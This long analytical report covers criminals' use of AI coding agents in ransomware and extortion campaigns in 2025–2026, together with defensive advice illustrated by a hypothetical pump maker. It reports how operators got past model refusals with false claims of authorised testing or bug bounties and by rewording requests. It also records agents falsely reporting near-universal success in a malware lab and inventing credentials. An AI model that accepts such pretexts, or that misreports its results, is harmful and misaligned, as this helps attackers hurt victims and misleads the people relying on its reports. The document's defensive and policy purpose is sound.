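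According to The Next Web, the cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers, none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The newer safeguards may work better, fewer criminals may have tried those models by August, or those who had may have been better at hiding it.

### An unending contest and the case for duties

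Curtis Simpson of Gambit told Reuters that the Aurora case showed AI providers were in a never-ending arms race with malicious users. "This is going to be a cat-and-mouse game," he said. The sessions partly support him. When the agent refused, the operator restarted the conversation and the work continued. A better safeguard would have led the operator to try something else.

But even if the contest never ends, delaying an intruder can help the victims. An intruder who loses three hours to a ban may still be exploring when Pellworth's staff arrive in the morning. Simpson's view also leaves open who decides how much effort the providers make. At present the providers seem largely to decide this themselves, and their incentives are mixed. Cursor and Anthropic earn money from active users, strict screening annoys honest customers, and Aurora's victims were not necessarily customers of either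 company.

The strongest reason for a legal duty is that these companies hold information the victims lack. Pellworth's records would show Anna logging in from an unusual address, while Cursor's and Anthropic's systems would handle the network's name and the operator's request for any administrator account. The law could require a company that discovers such a session to warn the victim promptly, as CloudSEK began to do voluntarily before it published.

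A warning would also settle whether Pellworth had agreed to a test, because an employee of Cursor or Anthropic, unlike the agent, can phone the company. If Carla did hire a tester, she can say so, and the mistake will have wasted only a few minutes. Wrongly refusing an honest tester would do much more harm. But a call to the wrong person could spoil a secret test, and finding the right contact at a small foreign company takes time. Someone would also have to read parts of a customer's session, which businesses with confidential code will dislike.

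A duty to prevent all misuse would be harder to defend. Nobody can meet it, and a provider that feared heavy penalties would probably refuse most security work, including defenders' work. Rules for model providers also become ineffective when criminals run a downloadable model on their own computers. SpaceX's terminal tool supports several such models, according to AlternativeTo, but SpaceX may still be able to monitor sessions that pass through its own systems, whichever model is running. A duty to warn should therefore apply to the product maker as well as the model provider, and their contract should state which of them gives the warning.

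## Protecting a network against this kind of attack

Aurora's agent used known methods and widely available tools against ordinary weaknesses. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment Aurora met à profit l'IA* (2026) describes the attacks as classic ransomware techniques with AI agents added. Measures that stop a human intruder would therefore have worked against the agent too. Sophos' June analysis of the malware laboratory, *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, states that attackers' use of AI "does not change how defenders should protect themselves", although AI helps attackers find gaps faster.

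The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave company leaders similar advice in June 2026. They want companies to expose fewer systems, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported machines, tighten access and practise responding to incidents. They concede that none of this is new. Their statement is for executives and leaves out technical settings. CloudSEK lists seven more specific countermeasures, which correspond to what the operator did. Nobody has tested how many of the victims these countermeasures would have protected.

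### The VPN login

At Pellworth Pumps, the attack starts with Anna's stolen password. A second login factor is something she needs besides the password, such as a code on her phone or a security key for her laptop. A criminal abroad who has bought the password has neither, so the gateway rejects the login and the agent never reaches the network.

A caller who pretends to be from the IT department can talk Anna into reading out a code. A security key gives her no code to read out, and it responds only to the genuine login page. According to Markovic, Sophos recommends this phishing-resistant type of authentication against Aurora.

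Many companies use a second factor, but not on every system. Sophos (2026) found that 97% of ransomware victims whose attackers got in with stolen credentials had it switched on in some form. In Sophos's own casework, however, it was missing where it was needed in 59% of cases. Cloud accounts often had it, but VPNs, firewall control pages and older applications did not. If Pellworth protected its email with a second factor but forgot the gateway, it would count among the 97%, and the criminals could still get in with Anna's password.

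Attackers can also get in without logging in. They may exploit a flaw in the gateway, so updates for such devices are urgent. Or they may persuade an employee to open a connection for them, as in the incident that Black Hills Information Security's *Introducing the Aur0ra Ransomware Group* describes. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) therefore recommends formal callbacks, which means Anna should hang up and phone Carla's department on a number she already has.

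Pellworth can also limit what a VPN connection can reach. Anna needs the mail, accounting and file servers. If the gateway blocks everything else, an agent that scans the network through her connection finds those three servers instead of the company's whole network.

### From Anna's account to Carla's

If an employee uses a domain administrator account to repair an old server, an intruder who later controls that server may be able to copy the account's credentials. The employee can avoid this by using an ordinary account for daily work and the domain administrator account only on a computer reserved for administration. CloudSEK advises companies to accept remote administration commands only from such computers.

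Carla's team can also look for indirect routes between accounts, using the same kind of mapping software as the agent. They don't need a stolen login and can spend a week on the search. If they find that Anna belongs to a group that can manage an old server, they can remove her from the group in a minute.

Programs have accounts too, often with wide permissions and a password that somebody chose years ago. CloudSEK recommends letting Windows manage these accounts where possible, so that each gets a long random password that is impractical to guess. A computer making, say, 100 billion guesses per second can try every password of eight lower-case letters in about two seconds, but it would need about 200 million billion years to try every password of 20 letters and digits. A long password gives no protection if Ben saves it in his browser and a thief steals it from there, so CloudSEK advises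 companies to treat browsers as a main target for password thieves.

The certificate system needs a separate check. UltraViolet Cyber calls misconfigured certificate systems a primary path to domain administrator access. Pellworth can stop employees from choosing the name on a certificate, or require a manager to approve each request. Approval suits cases where the applicant needs to supply a name, such as for a new web server. Carla should also check the certificates the system has already issued. If an intruder obtained one in her name last week, it will work until it expires or she revokes it, even if she corrects the setting and changes her password.

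CloudSEK also wants companies to make Windows machines sign their messages to each other. An intruder who only passes on another machine's proof of identity can't produce the signature, so the receiving machine rejects the message.

Obsolete systems undermine much of this work. CloudSEK found that the operator repeatedly used machines whose manufacturers no longer supported them, and known weaknesses in such machines are usually never fixed. Pellworth's factory may have one that runs a test bench and would be very expensive to replace. In that case, Carla can put it on a separate part of the network where it communicates only with the test bench. An agent with Anna's login could not then reach it.

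### Backups and virtual machines

If Pellworth's backup server accepts accounts from Active Directory, an intruder who takes over Carla's account also gets the backups. CloudSEK therefore recommends separate credentials and a separate part of the network for backup systems. Carla would log in to the backups with an account that exists only there, with its own password and preferably its own second factor. An intruder who had taken over her Active Directory account would still have to find another way into the backups.

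UltraViolet Cyber adds that companies should keep some copies offline and in a form that nobody can alter or delete for a set time, which protects the copies even if an intruder gets into the backup server. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), summarising Sophos's survey, reports that 66% of the organisations whose data was encrypted restored it from backups, up from 54% the year before, and 48% paid to restore it. Since these figures total 114%, at least 14% did both. Some backups were presumably incomplete or slow to restore, which a company can discover in advance only by practising a restore.

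The host that runs Pellworth's virtual machines should also have its own credentials, because a single login there can stop the mail, accounting and file servers together. Intruders are hard to detect on the host, and Kaspersky's *ESXi ransomware* (November 2026) discusses why this layer remains difficult to monitor. The host does keep useful records, which according to Google Cloud include direct logins, failed login attempts and changes in the state of virtual machines. Pellworth should send these records to another machine as they are created, since an intruder who controls the host could erase the local copies.

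### Recognising an agent or recognising the behaviour

Pellworth would have had little chance of detecting that the attacker was using an AI agent. When Aurora's agent connected through a VPN or relay, the victim's records would have contained logins and network traffic that a person with the same tools could have produced. Blocking Cursor on Pellworth's network would not have helped, because the operator's conversation with the agent passed between the operator's computer and Cursor's systems.

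Even specialists find it hard to establish whether an attacker used AI. In the year to June 2026, Sophos had 86 cases tagged as involving AI, but its analysts confirmed hostile use of AI in only 34. They added four cases from other investigations, including one that involved Cursor.

The behaviour is easier to recognise, and a company can respond to it without knowing who or what is behind it.

| What the attacker does at Pellworth | What the records show | Possible innocent explanation |
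|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the VPN | Anna connects from an unfamiliar place | She is travelling |
| Explores the network | Her account contacts hundreds of machines in minutes | Hardly any, for an accountant |
| Searches for passwords | She opens thousands of files she has never used | An audit |
| Abuses the certificate system | Anna's account obtains a certificate in Carla's name | Almost none |
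| Takes over an administrator account | Carla's account appears on a computer she never uses | An emergency repair |
| Approaches the backups | An unfamiliar account tries to log in to the backup server | A new technician made a mistake |
| Prepares the encryption | Large archives appear and security software stops | Maintenance |

UltraViolet Cyber points out that attacks by agents still rely on common scanning and mapping tools, which security staff can watch for. Attackers may disable the software that would raise the alarm, so staff should also be alerted when that software stops reporting. In an August attack that Vali Cyber describes, Aurora's hackers switched off Microsoft's security program before they stole data.

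The agent's many failures may have made it easier to notice. If each failed command has a 5% chance of causing an alert, a careful person who fails ten times has a 40% chance of triggering at least one, while an agent that fails 40 times has an 87% chance. The defender's real advantage is smaller, because some commands fail on the attacker's own computer and never reach the victim, and because an operator can order the agent to be quieter. Repeated failures from one account are still worth an alert, whether a person or an agent causes them.

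Defenders should block Anna's account long before they investigate whether an agent took part, which is more useful to know after the attack. In the European schools case, Baciu could distinguish the work of a person at a keyboard from that of an agent. Investigators can use such findings to identify which AI company to contact, and responders can use them to judge how quickly the intruder might try another route.

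### How much time defenders have

Security companies describe speed as the main thing AI changes. In Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026), its technology chief John Peterson says that attacks have become faster, but attackers still have to get in, move around and take data out through channels that defenders can observe. Sophos gives an example of weeks shrinking to days, but this refers to the time attackers spent developing and testing tools, not the time between a break-in and encryption.

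The incident-response firm Mandiant found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Long espionage operations and North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities caused much of the increase, with a median of 122 days in both groups. The overall median covers every kind of intrusion and measures the time until discovery, so a company can't count on having two weeks before ransomware starts. The 22 seconds in the headline refers to how quickly one criminal group passes its access to another, not to how much warning a company gets.

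The fastest attacks leave almost no time to respond. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *A ransomware speed record* cites a report by the security firm Barracuda in which the ransomware group Akira took three hours to go from first access to full encryption. That was the fastest attack Barracuda observed, so it is a reasonable test for an emergency plan, though not a typical attack.

The important measure for defenders is the time left after they react. Suppose an intruder needs ten hours to start encrypting files, and Pellworth needs three hours to notice an alert, wake somebody and cut the connection. Pellworth then has seven hours to spare. If an agent halves the attacker's time, which is at the upper end of Gambit's rough estimate, Pellworth has only two hours to spare, about 71% less than before. A three-hour attack would leave it no margin.

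Many companies already react too late. Sophos (2026) reports that 56% of ransomware attacks encrypted data. Defenders did not stop all of the other 44%, since some criminals only steal data.

### Automatic containment

Automating the first response is the quickest way to gain time. When a certificate in Carla's name is issued to Anna's account, a program can block the account and end its VPN connection within a minute, at any hour, and a person can investigate afterwards. The program has to do both, because a ticket the intruder already has may remain valid after the account is blocked. Mandiant notes that stopping an intruder who controls one machine is much easier than recovering from what follows.

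The software will sometimes lock out innocent employees. If it locks out one Pellworth employee for half an hour every week, the company loses 26 working hours a year. A ransomware attack that stops all 200 employees from working for five eight-hour days loses 8,000. On these invented figures, automatic containment would save more time than it lost if it prevented one such attack in about 300 years. This comparison favors containment too much, because containment can fail and a lockout on payday can waste more than half an hour of one person's time. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify automatic action against ordinary accounts and single computers.

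A person should decide whether to disconnect domain controllers or the virtual-machine host, because if the software disconnected them by mistake, it would stop the company as effectively as Aurora could. Someone with the authority to decide therefore has to be reachable at night. A firm of Pellworth's size can hire an outside monitoring service for this, although the companies that recommend constant monitoring often sell it.

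If the intruder has already reached Carla's account, blocking Anna is no longer enough. CloudSEK advises companies in this position to twice change the password behind the key that Active Directory uses for its tickets. Active Directory still accepts the previous key after one change, so forged tickets could still work. Staff have to wait until every domain controller has received the first change before making the second, or they may lock out their own systems.

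Defenders also have to cope with the scale of attacks, as well as their speed. In *CISA executive warns OT sector*, Kauffman quotes Nick Andersen of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who said of an earlier espionage campaign that the basics of defence still apply but that attackers can now work on a scale defenders aren't used to. If agents make each break-in take less work, criminals can attack companies that were once too small to be worth the effort. Pellworth might then face several attempts a year instead of one, with the same few people in Carla's department to deal with them. The Five Eyes agencies advise companies to test their response plans before an attack. Pellworth could do this by calling the person on duty at two in the morning to find out whether that person knows how to disconnect the VPN and is allowed to do it.

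## Earlier break-ins by individuals using AI models

Before Aurora's operator began the first recorded session on 8 April 2026, other criminals had used AI agents inside their victims' networks. Anthropic described one of them in August 2025, and Gambit described another in February 2026. A third hacker had a stolen copy of an agent by mid-February, but his case became public only in June. Each seems to have worked alone.

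### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. The campaign "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, the company identified the case in June, so at least some of the attacks probably took place in the spring or early summer.

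Claude did more in these break-ins than Aurora's agent is known to have done. Claude scanned thousands of VPN gateways for weaknesses, collected credentials, disguised malicious programs as ordinary software and helped copy data out of the networks. It then read the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay, and wrote a ransom note to match. The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods but left many decisions to it, including which data to take. Even so, Anthropic later wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop".

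In the same file, the criminal falsely presented the attacks as authorised security testing under official support contracts. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the file, the criminal also asks Claude to communicate in Russian. Aurora's operator also wrote in Russian and made a similar claim, but both habits are far too common among hackers to connect the two cases.

The ransom notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, and sometimes more. Victims had two or three days to pay. The criminal pressured them mainly by threatening to publish the stolen data, and did not encrypt their files. Anthropic reports no payments, but this is weak evidence that nobody paid, because Anthropic could see what Claude did but not the channels through which a victim would have paid.

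All the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the instructions and ransom notes it published are simulated examples, so outsiders can't check its account against the originals. The account is probably more reliable on what Claude did than on how much harm the victims suffered. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts, shared technical traces with partners and began work on a classifier and a second detection method for this kind of activity.

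### The Mexican government agencies

Gambit discovered the Mexican case much as it later discovered Aurora's, by finding a hacker's publicly accessible conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit published its first findings as it announced $61 million in funding, so the firm had a reason to want attention. It published a technical report on 10 April, two days after Aurora's first recorded session.

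Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) summarises unusually detailed records of how one operator broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The operator wrote 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Gambit counted only "hundreds" of malicious operations in Aurora's 28 sessions, so the Mexican hacker probably relied on the agent more heavily, though the two counts may not measure the same thing.

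Claude found weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and ran commands inside the networks. The hacker passed data from the servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis and used the results to give Claude its next tasks. The hacker also asked Claude where else the government kept identity records, so Claude helped choose targets as well as attack them.

To get this help, the hacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays to people who find flaws in its systems. When the hacker also told Claude to delete logs, it replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which remained in effect in later sessions. Claude still refused some requests, but the hacker no longer had to repeat the argument at the start of each session. Aurora's operator did have to repeat the claim that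 the work was a test after refusals, but none of the orders the press has quoted from Aurora's chats contradicts that claim as plainly as an order to delete logs.

The hacker took about 150 GB of data, including material from 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the number of people affected must be lower. The records may include companies, dead people and duplicates. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* also reports the theft of 15.5 million vehicle records, and attributes the attacks to a small group rather than one person.

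Some of the alleged victims dispute the findings. Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. They may be right, they may have missed the break-in, or they may prefer not to admit it. It is unknown whether the hacker made any money. Check Point Research calls the attacks financially motivated, but in February Gambit could not tell what, if anything, the hacker had done with the stolen identities.

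Anthropic and OpenAI banned the hacker's accounts. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. That claim is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that ChatGPT explained how to move through networks and estimated the risk of detection. OpenAI may have meant only the requests that its systems recognised as violations.

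The bans may not have stopped the hacker. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses the Mexican breach alongside activity in Latin America that continued until at least June 2026. The same people may have been responsible for both.

### The hacker in Ethiopia

The third hacker's main agent was a stolen installation of Claude. On 2 February 2026 somebody broke into a server on which a software developer used Claude for website design, and on 16 February the hacker copied the whole installation to a machine he controlled. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reconstructs these events from the agent's logs. An identity check of the kind discussed earlier might have found nothing wrong, because the installation belonged to an honest developer.

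The hacker later ran Claude and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex on yet another person's server. The server's owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the hacker's working directory and gave it to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. The files included more than 1,000 agent sessions and records of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

The agent supplied most of the skill in these attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the hacker typically gave a vague order, and Claude looked for exposed systems, wrote the attack program, tested the access and collected data. He was inexperienced and careless, asking Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and location and later confirming his home internet address to it. The researchers concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa.

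He described his requests as authorised red-team work or security research. The logs contain ten blocks for policy violations, nine by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by Codex, or about one per hundred sessions. The true rate may be higher, because the total may include the developer's old sessions, which were also in the stolen installation. Even if half the sessions were the developer's, the rate would be about 2%. Claude also blocked OALABS's researchers several times while they were building a program to analyse the logs.

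Most of the agents' refusals came when the hacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The agents often recognised, correctly, that an honest tester would have no reason to ask. After he reworded his requests, Claude ranked the companies by how much ransom they might pay and suggested strategies including extortion and selling access. Aurora already had a way of making money, so its operator had less need to ask such questions, and the Cursor agent may never have received the kind of request most likely to expose the lie.

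BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that the Ethiopian hacker also tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency. The logs contain no confirmation that he earned anything from this or from the companies' data. Help Net Security reports no reaction from Anthropic or OpenAI. Banning the Claude account would have affected both the developer and the hacker, who had other stolen copies of Claude in his files.

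### The disputed espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Claude sometimes invented results, such as credentials that did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

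According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attacks. Toby Murray pointed out in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these traces, other organisations could not tell whether they had been victims too. Another specialist, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Mexican records, which outsiders recovered, have since made the general method more believable because they document a similar setup, but they can't confirm the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic did publish technical traces for several groups in its September 2026 report, and wrote there that the campaign's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

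### What Aurora had that the lone hackers lacked

Aurora stands out among these cases for the criminal business around its agent. At least one earlier agent was more independent, and at least one had already worked inside a victim's network. In the three earlier cases, the AI also helped find a way in, while Aurora's operator found one without the AI.

| | 17 organisations | Mexico | Ethiopia | Aurora |
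|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | Anthropic's own records | Conversations the hacker left exposed | Files copied by the owner of a hijacked server | The operator's open directory |
| AI's part in getting in | Searched for weak VPN gateways | Found and exploited flaws | Found and exploited flaws | None known |
| Encryption software | Not used | None reported | None reported | The group's own, placed by hand |
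| Leak site | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Known income | None | None | None | Ransoms, though none traced to an attack that used the agent |

If a lone hacker copies Pellworth's payroll records and demands $75,000, the factory keeps running and Carla's department has time to investigate. Pellworth has never heard of the hacker, so it can't judge whether they would publish the records if the company refused, or delete them if it paid. If Aurora encrypts the servers, the business stops and every day of delay costs money. Pellworth can also visit the leak site and see what happened to companies that refused to pay.

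Encryption software and a leak site are not especially hard to get. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a criminal who sold ransomware written with AI, and its September 2026 report describes a lone political hacker who ran a leak site. Aurora's site was new during the recorded sessions, so it can't have given the group much of a reputation yet. Collecting the money may be harder, because a criminal has to negotiate with the company, receive a large sum and move it without being identified by the police. Aurora had done this at least twice, according to CloudSEK's count of confirmed payments. The Ethiopian hacker had written advice on extortion from Claude but no confirmed income.

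How much an agent is worth to a criminal depends on whether the criminal can get victims to pay. Suppose an agent lets each attacker break into 20 companies instead of ten. A lone hacker who can't get anyone to pay still earns nothing, while a group that collects $200,000 from one victim in ten earns $400,000 instead of $200,000. If this reasoning is right, established groups stand to gain more money from agents than amateurs do, even though amateurs gain more skill. The known cases are consistent with this but too few to establish it, and nobody has shown that the agent raised Aurora's income.

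The comparison may also make lone hackers look less successful than they are. Check Point Research notes that all the operations in its digest came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, not the victims' defences. A lone hacker who kept the logs private and quietly collected a ransom would not appear in the table. Christeyns's monitoring did catch Aurora's intruder, but the hackers' open server revealed the agent's part in the attack.

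## Other criminal uses of AI reported in the summer of 2026

Between June and August 2026, security companies described criminals who used AI to build tools, collect passwords, sort stolen data and frighten victims into paying. These companies all sell protection against such attacks. Some of their reports are more cautious than the coverage of them, and others make large claims that their evidence only partly supports.

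### The malware laboratory

The laboratory that Sophos described in June was discovered when an unfamiliar computer registered under a Sophos customer's account and set off alerts about malicious files in a test folder. The laboratory's owner was building a toolkit meant to let an intruder who had broken into a company's network work there undetected by its security software. The owner developed the programs in Cursor, partly with AI, and tested them on virtual machines. One ran Sophos's security product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had neither, for comparison.

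An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 coordinated the work and set rules for the other agents, which tested programs, wrote documentation and set up machines. The toolkit grew to nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques. At first the agents reported many failures, but after several rounds of changes they reported almost universal success. Sophos found that the recorded test results did not necessarily support this, and it could not explain the discrepancy. If the agents were wrong, an attacker who relied on their reports could set off the alarms in a real network that the tools were supposed to avoid.

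People directed the project throughout, reviewing the results and deciding what to change, while the agents mainly coordinated tasks and helped with experiments. One part of the toolkit explores a company's Active Directory automatically, choosing each step from a fixed list based on what the previous step found. It resembles an AI agent but does not use a language model to reason.

Sophos linked the toolkit to known ransomware attacks and data theft but did not name a group in its June report. By November, it had high confidence that Aurora's core group had used AI to test its tools against security software. Both accounts involve Cursor, Anthropic's models and people working in Russian, so the laboratory may have been Aurora's own. If so, the June report describes an earlier stage of Aurora's use of AI, not a second group that independently decided to use it.

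### FortiBleed

Many companies use FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, as VPN gateways. In the FortiBleed campaign, criminals used a home-made program to make these firewalls record the user names and passwords that passed through them. If Pellworth Pumps had such a firewall, the criminals could have captured Anna's password without tricking her. If she changed it, they could have captured the new one at her next login.

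SOCRadar (2026), the security firm that investigated the campaign, says that the criminals targeted more than 430,000 firewalls. It tracked scans of about 11,250 FortiGate login pages and confirmed that the criminals had administrator access on 409 targets. On 354 of those, they then took over the domain, which at Pellworth would mean getting an account like Carla's. SOCRadar confirmed that at least 12 ransomware attacks followed, or about 3% of the 354. The true share may be higher, because SOCRadar could count only the attacks it found and the criminals may not have finished with the other networks.

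On 1 July, SOCRadar linked the campaign to INC and Lynx, two ransomware-as-a-service groups. It had found the computer of a member known as TOXMAN, who was logged in to the pages where both groups negotiate with victims. The computer also had a connection to one of FortiBleed's servers. Further evidence of the link came from a separate server that held INC's ransomware and data on five victims, three of which also appeared in FortiBleed's files: a Chinese manufacturer, a Taiwanese manufacturer and a Japanese food wholesaler.

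SOCRadar's full report, *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026), describes how TOXMAN used AI to write tools, plan attacks on FortiGate firewalls, and search open-source programs for flaws unknown to their makers. TOXMAN built a system of several cooperating agents for the search. SOCRadar considers it highly likely that the attackers found and exploited such a flaw in Nextcloud, a program for storing and sharing files, but was still checking this when it published the report. If SOCRadar is right, TOXMAN's agents found a previously unknown flaw, which Aurora's agents are not known to have done, since they used only known methods.

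The campaign also relied on a team of more than 20 people, from lead operators to technical support, who were listed in an internal spreadsheet. Pellworth's row would have shown its firewall's address, a working login, its estimated revenue and the name of the criminal assigned to it. The members marked some targets, often schools, hospitals and social organisations, as not interesting.

According to Risky Business' *Fortibleed* (2026), a podcast interview with SOCRadar's security chief, the team used AI to design, implement and operate every part of the campaign. The written report supports a narrower claim, that TOXMAN handled the AI systems while other members, including the suspected leader, explored victims' networks by hand. SOCRadar's figures cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how many of the 354 takeovers depended on AI.

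### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July the cloud security firm Sysdig reported what it considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. It calls the attacker JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker got into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building applications on language models. The agent searched this server for passwords and keys, then attacked a second server, which held a company's database and the settings that its other programs needed to run. It encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases.

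Clark's strongest evidence that a model ran the attack is how quickly it corrected its mistakes. After one login failed, the agent took 31 seconds to find the cause and send 15 lines of code that fixed it. It sent more than 600 pieces of code, with comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent also reacted to text that somebody had planted on the server, in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The planted text suggests that the first server was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig could record the attack so closely.

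A person may still have helped at important moments. Sysdig did not see where the agent got the database's administrator password and had no access to the operator's instructions. The operator could have supplied the password, as Aurora's operator supplied VPN logins. Aaron Walton points out in Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a human, apparently an unskilled one, still directed the model. So "from start to finish" covers only the steps after a criminal had decided to attack. By contrast, no human attacker was involved when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

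### Why JADEPUFFER failed as a business

Ransomware groups sell victims the key to their encrypted files. JADEPUFFER's agent created a random key, displayed it once, and did not save it or send it anywhere. A copy might survive in the agent's log if the displayed text was returned to the agent, but Clark treats the key as lost.

Suppose this had happened at Pellworth. Before paying, Carla could send the criminals one encrypted file and ask them to restore it as proof. They would fail, and she would have no reason to pay. If she paid without testing them, she would get nothing back, and later victims who heard about it would not pay. Even a working key would not have restored the deleted databases. A comment in the agent's code mentions a copy on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that one existed.

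The ransom might not have reached the criminals either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so it appears many times in the data used to train language models. The agent may have filled in this example instead of the criminals' own address, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger.

However, the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over its history, and somebody moves every deposit out immediately. Clark therefore doesn't rule out that the operator controls the wallet and gave the agent its address. The 46 bitcoin are not evidence of ransom income, because they cover the wallet's whole history and people may send money to a well-known example address by mistake. If the operator does control the wallet, JADEPUFFER could have collected a ransom from a victim who didn't ask for proof, but it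 could not have built a lasting business without the key.

The operator soon corrected the worst of these mistakes. On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that JADEPUFFER had returned to the same Langflow server with a proper ransomware program, whose ransom note gave the same contact address. The program encrypts its file-encryption key with a public key, so whoever holds the matching private key should be able to restore the files. It mainly targets files containing trained AI models and their training data.

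The agent failed to download the program, apparently because it asked for the wrong file name. It then wrote and revised six scripts in less than five and a half minutes to get the program onto the underlying machine by another route. Clark does not say how many files this second attack encrypted or whether anyone paid.

Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's trained model costs $75,000 to $500,000, and argues that companies often cannot restore these models from backups. But a company can keep a spare copy of the model's files, as Clark also recommends. Sysdig found no sign that JADEPUFFER stole data in the second attack, and the program cannot send files out, so a victim with a good copy would have little reason to pay.

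### FulcrumSec and DragonForce

FulcrumSec steals data and threatens to publish it, without encrypting anything. It usually gets in with passwords or keys that companies have left exposed, mostly in cloud systems. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (July 2026) describes how the group seems to use language models after the theft.

A stolen database can be difficult to use. Pellworth's payroll system might keep names, salaries and bank accounts in separate tables, connected only by an employee number. A thief who doesn't know this would struggle to match the records. A language model could work out the connection in minutes, and the thief could then send Carla her own salary and bank details, which she would find harder to dismiss than a claim to have 40 GB of the company's data.

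FulcrumSec did something similar in a negotiation that GuidePoint Security observed. It explained to the victim, step by step, how to link customers' names to their bank accounts, driving licences and private notes. This showed that the group understood what it had stolen. It also gave the group a reason for its price. Other groups commonly base their demands on a company's size and revenue, which they look up in business directories.

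GuidePoint Security inferred that a model had done this work, based on the complexity of the explanation, the short time available and the unusually clear English. The language is weak evidence, because the company also notes that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers. The short time is also less convincing than it seems. In GuidePoint Security's re-creation of the message, FulcrumSec says that almost every table shared a single key, which would have made the connections easier for a person to find.

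FulcrumSec's own statements make it more likely that the group used AI. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare newsletter, reports that FulcrumSec stole data from the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and claimed to have used a team of AI agents to analyse it. After breaking into the technology company Avnet in October 2025, the group claimed that ChatGPT had summarised the stolen data, and that it had paid for this with an OpenAI key taken from Avnet. FulcrumSec likes to boast, but its claims are consistent with GuidePoint Security's observations.

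FulcrumSec first demanded $25 million from Novo Nordisk. It said that it had 1.3 terabytes of data, including data on five undisclosed drug programmes, and that this could save a competitor three to five years of work. Uren does not report that Novo Nordisk paid.

There is weaker evidence that DragonForce, a large ransomware-as-a-service group, uses AI. In negotiations and in advertisements for affiliates, the group claims to employ lawyers. GuidePoint Security considers this almost certainly false and concludes that the "lawyer" is a language model. A model could easily write Pellworth a confident letter about the fines it faces for losing its employees' data, and the letter could alarm Carla even if it were wrong. But criminals could claim to have lawyers without using AI, and GuidePoint Security publishes no message from DragonForce that would show the group used a model.

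GuidePoint Security also concludes that fears of a new class of AI-driven attacks remain "largely unrealized", and that criminals mostly use AI to do familiar work more cheaply. It published this within days of Sysdig's announcement about JADEPUFFER. The two reports are compatible, since one unusual attack is weak evidence of how most criminals work.

### Gambit's August study

In August, Gambit published *AI Across the Intrusion Lifecycle*, a study of three unrelated attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* summarises it. The attacker most like Aurora's operator used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, against six organisations in late June. Gambit has medium confidence that this person worked with The Gentlemen's ransomware.

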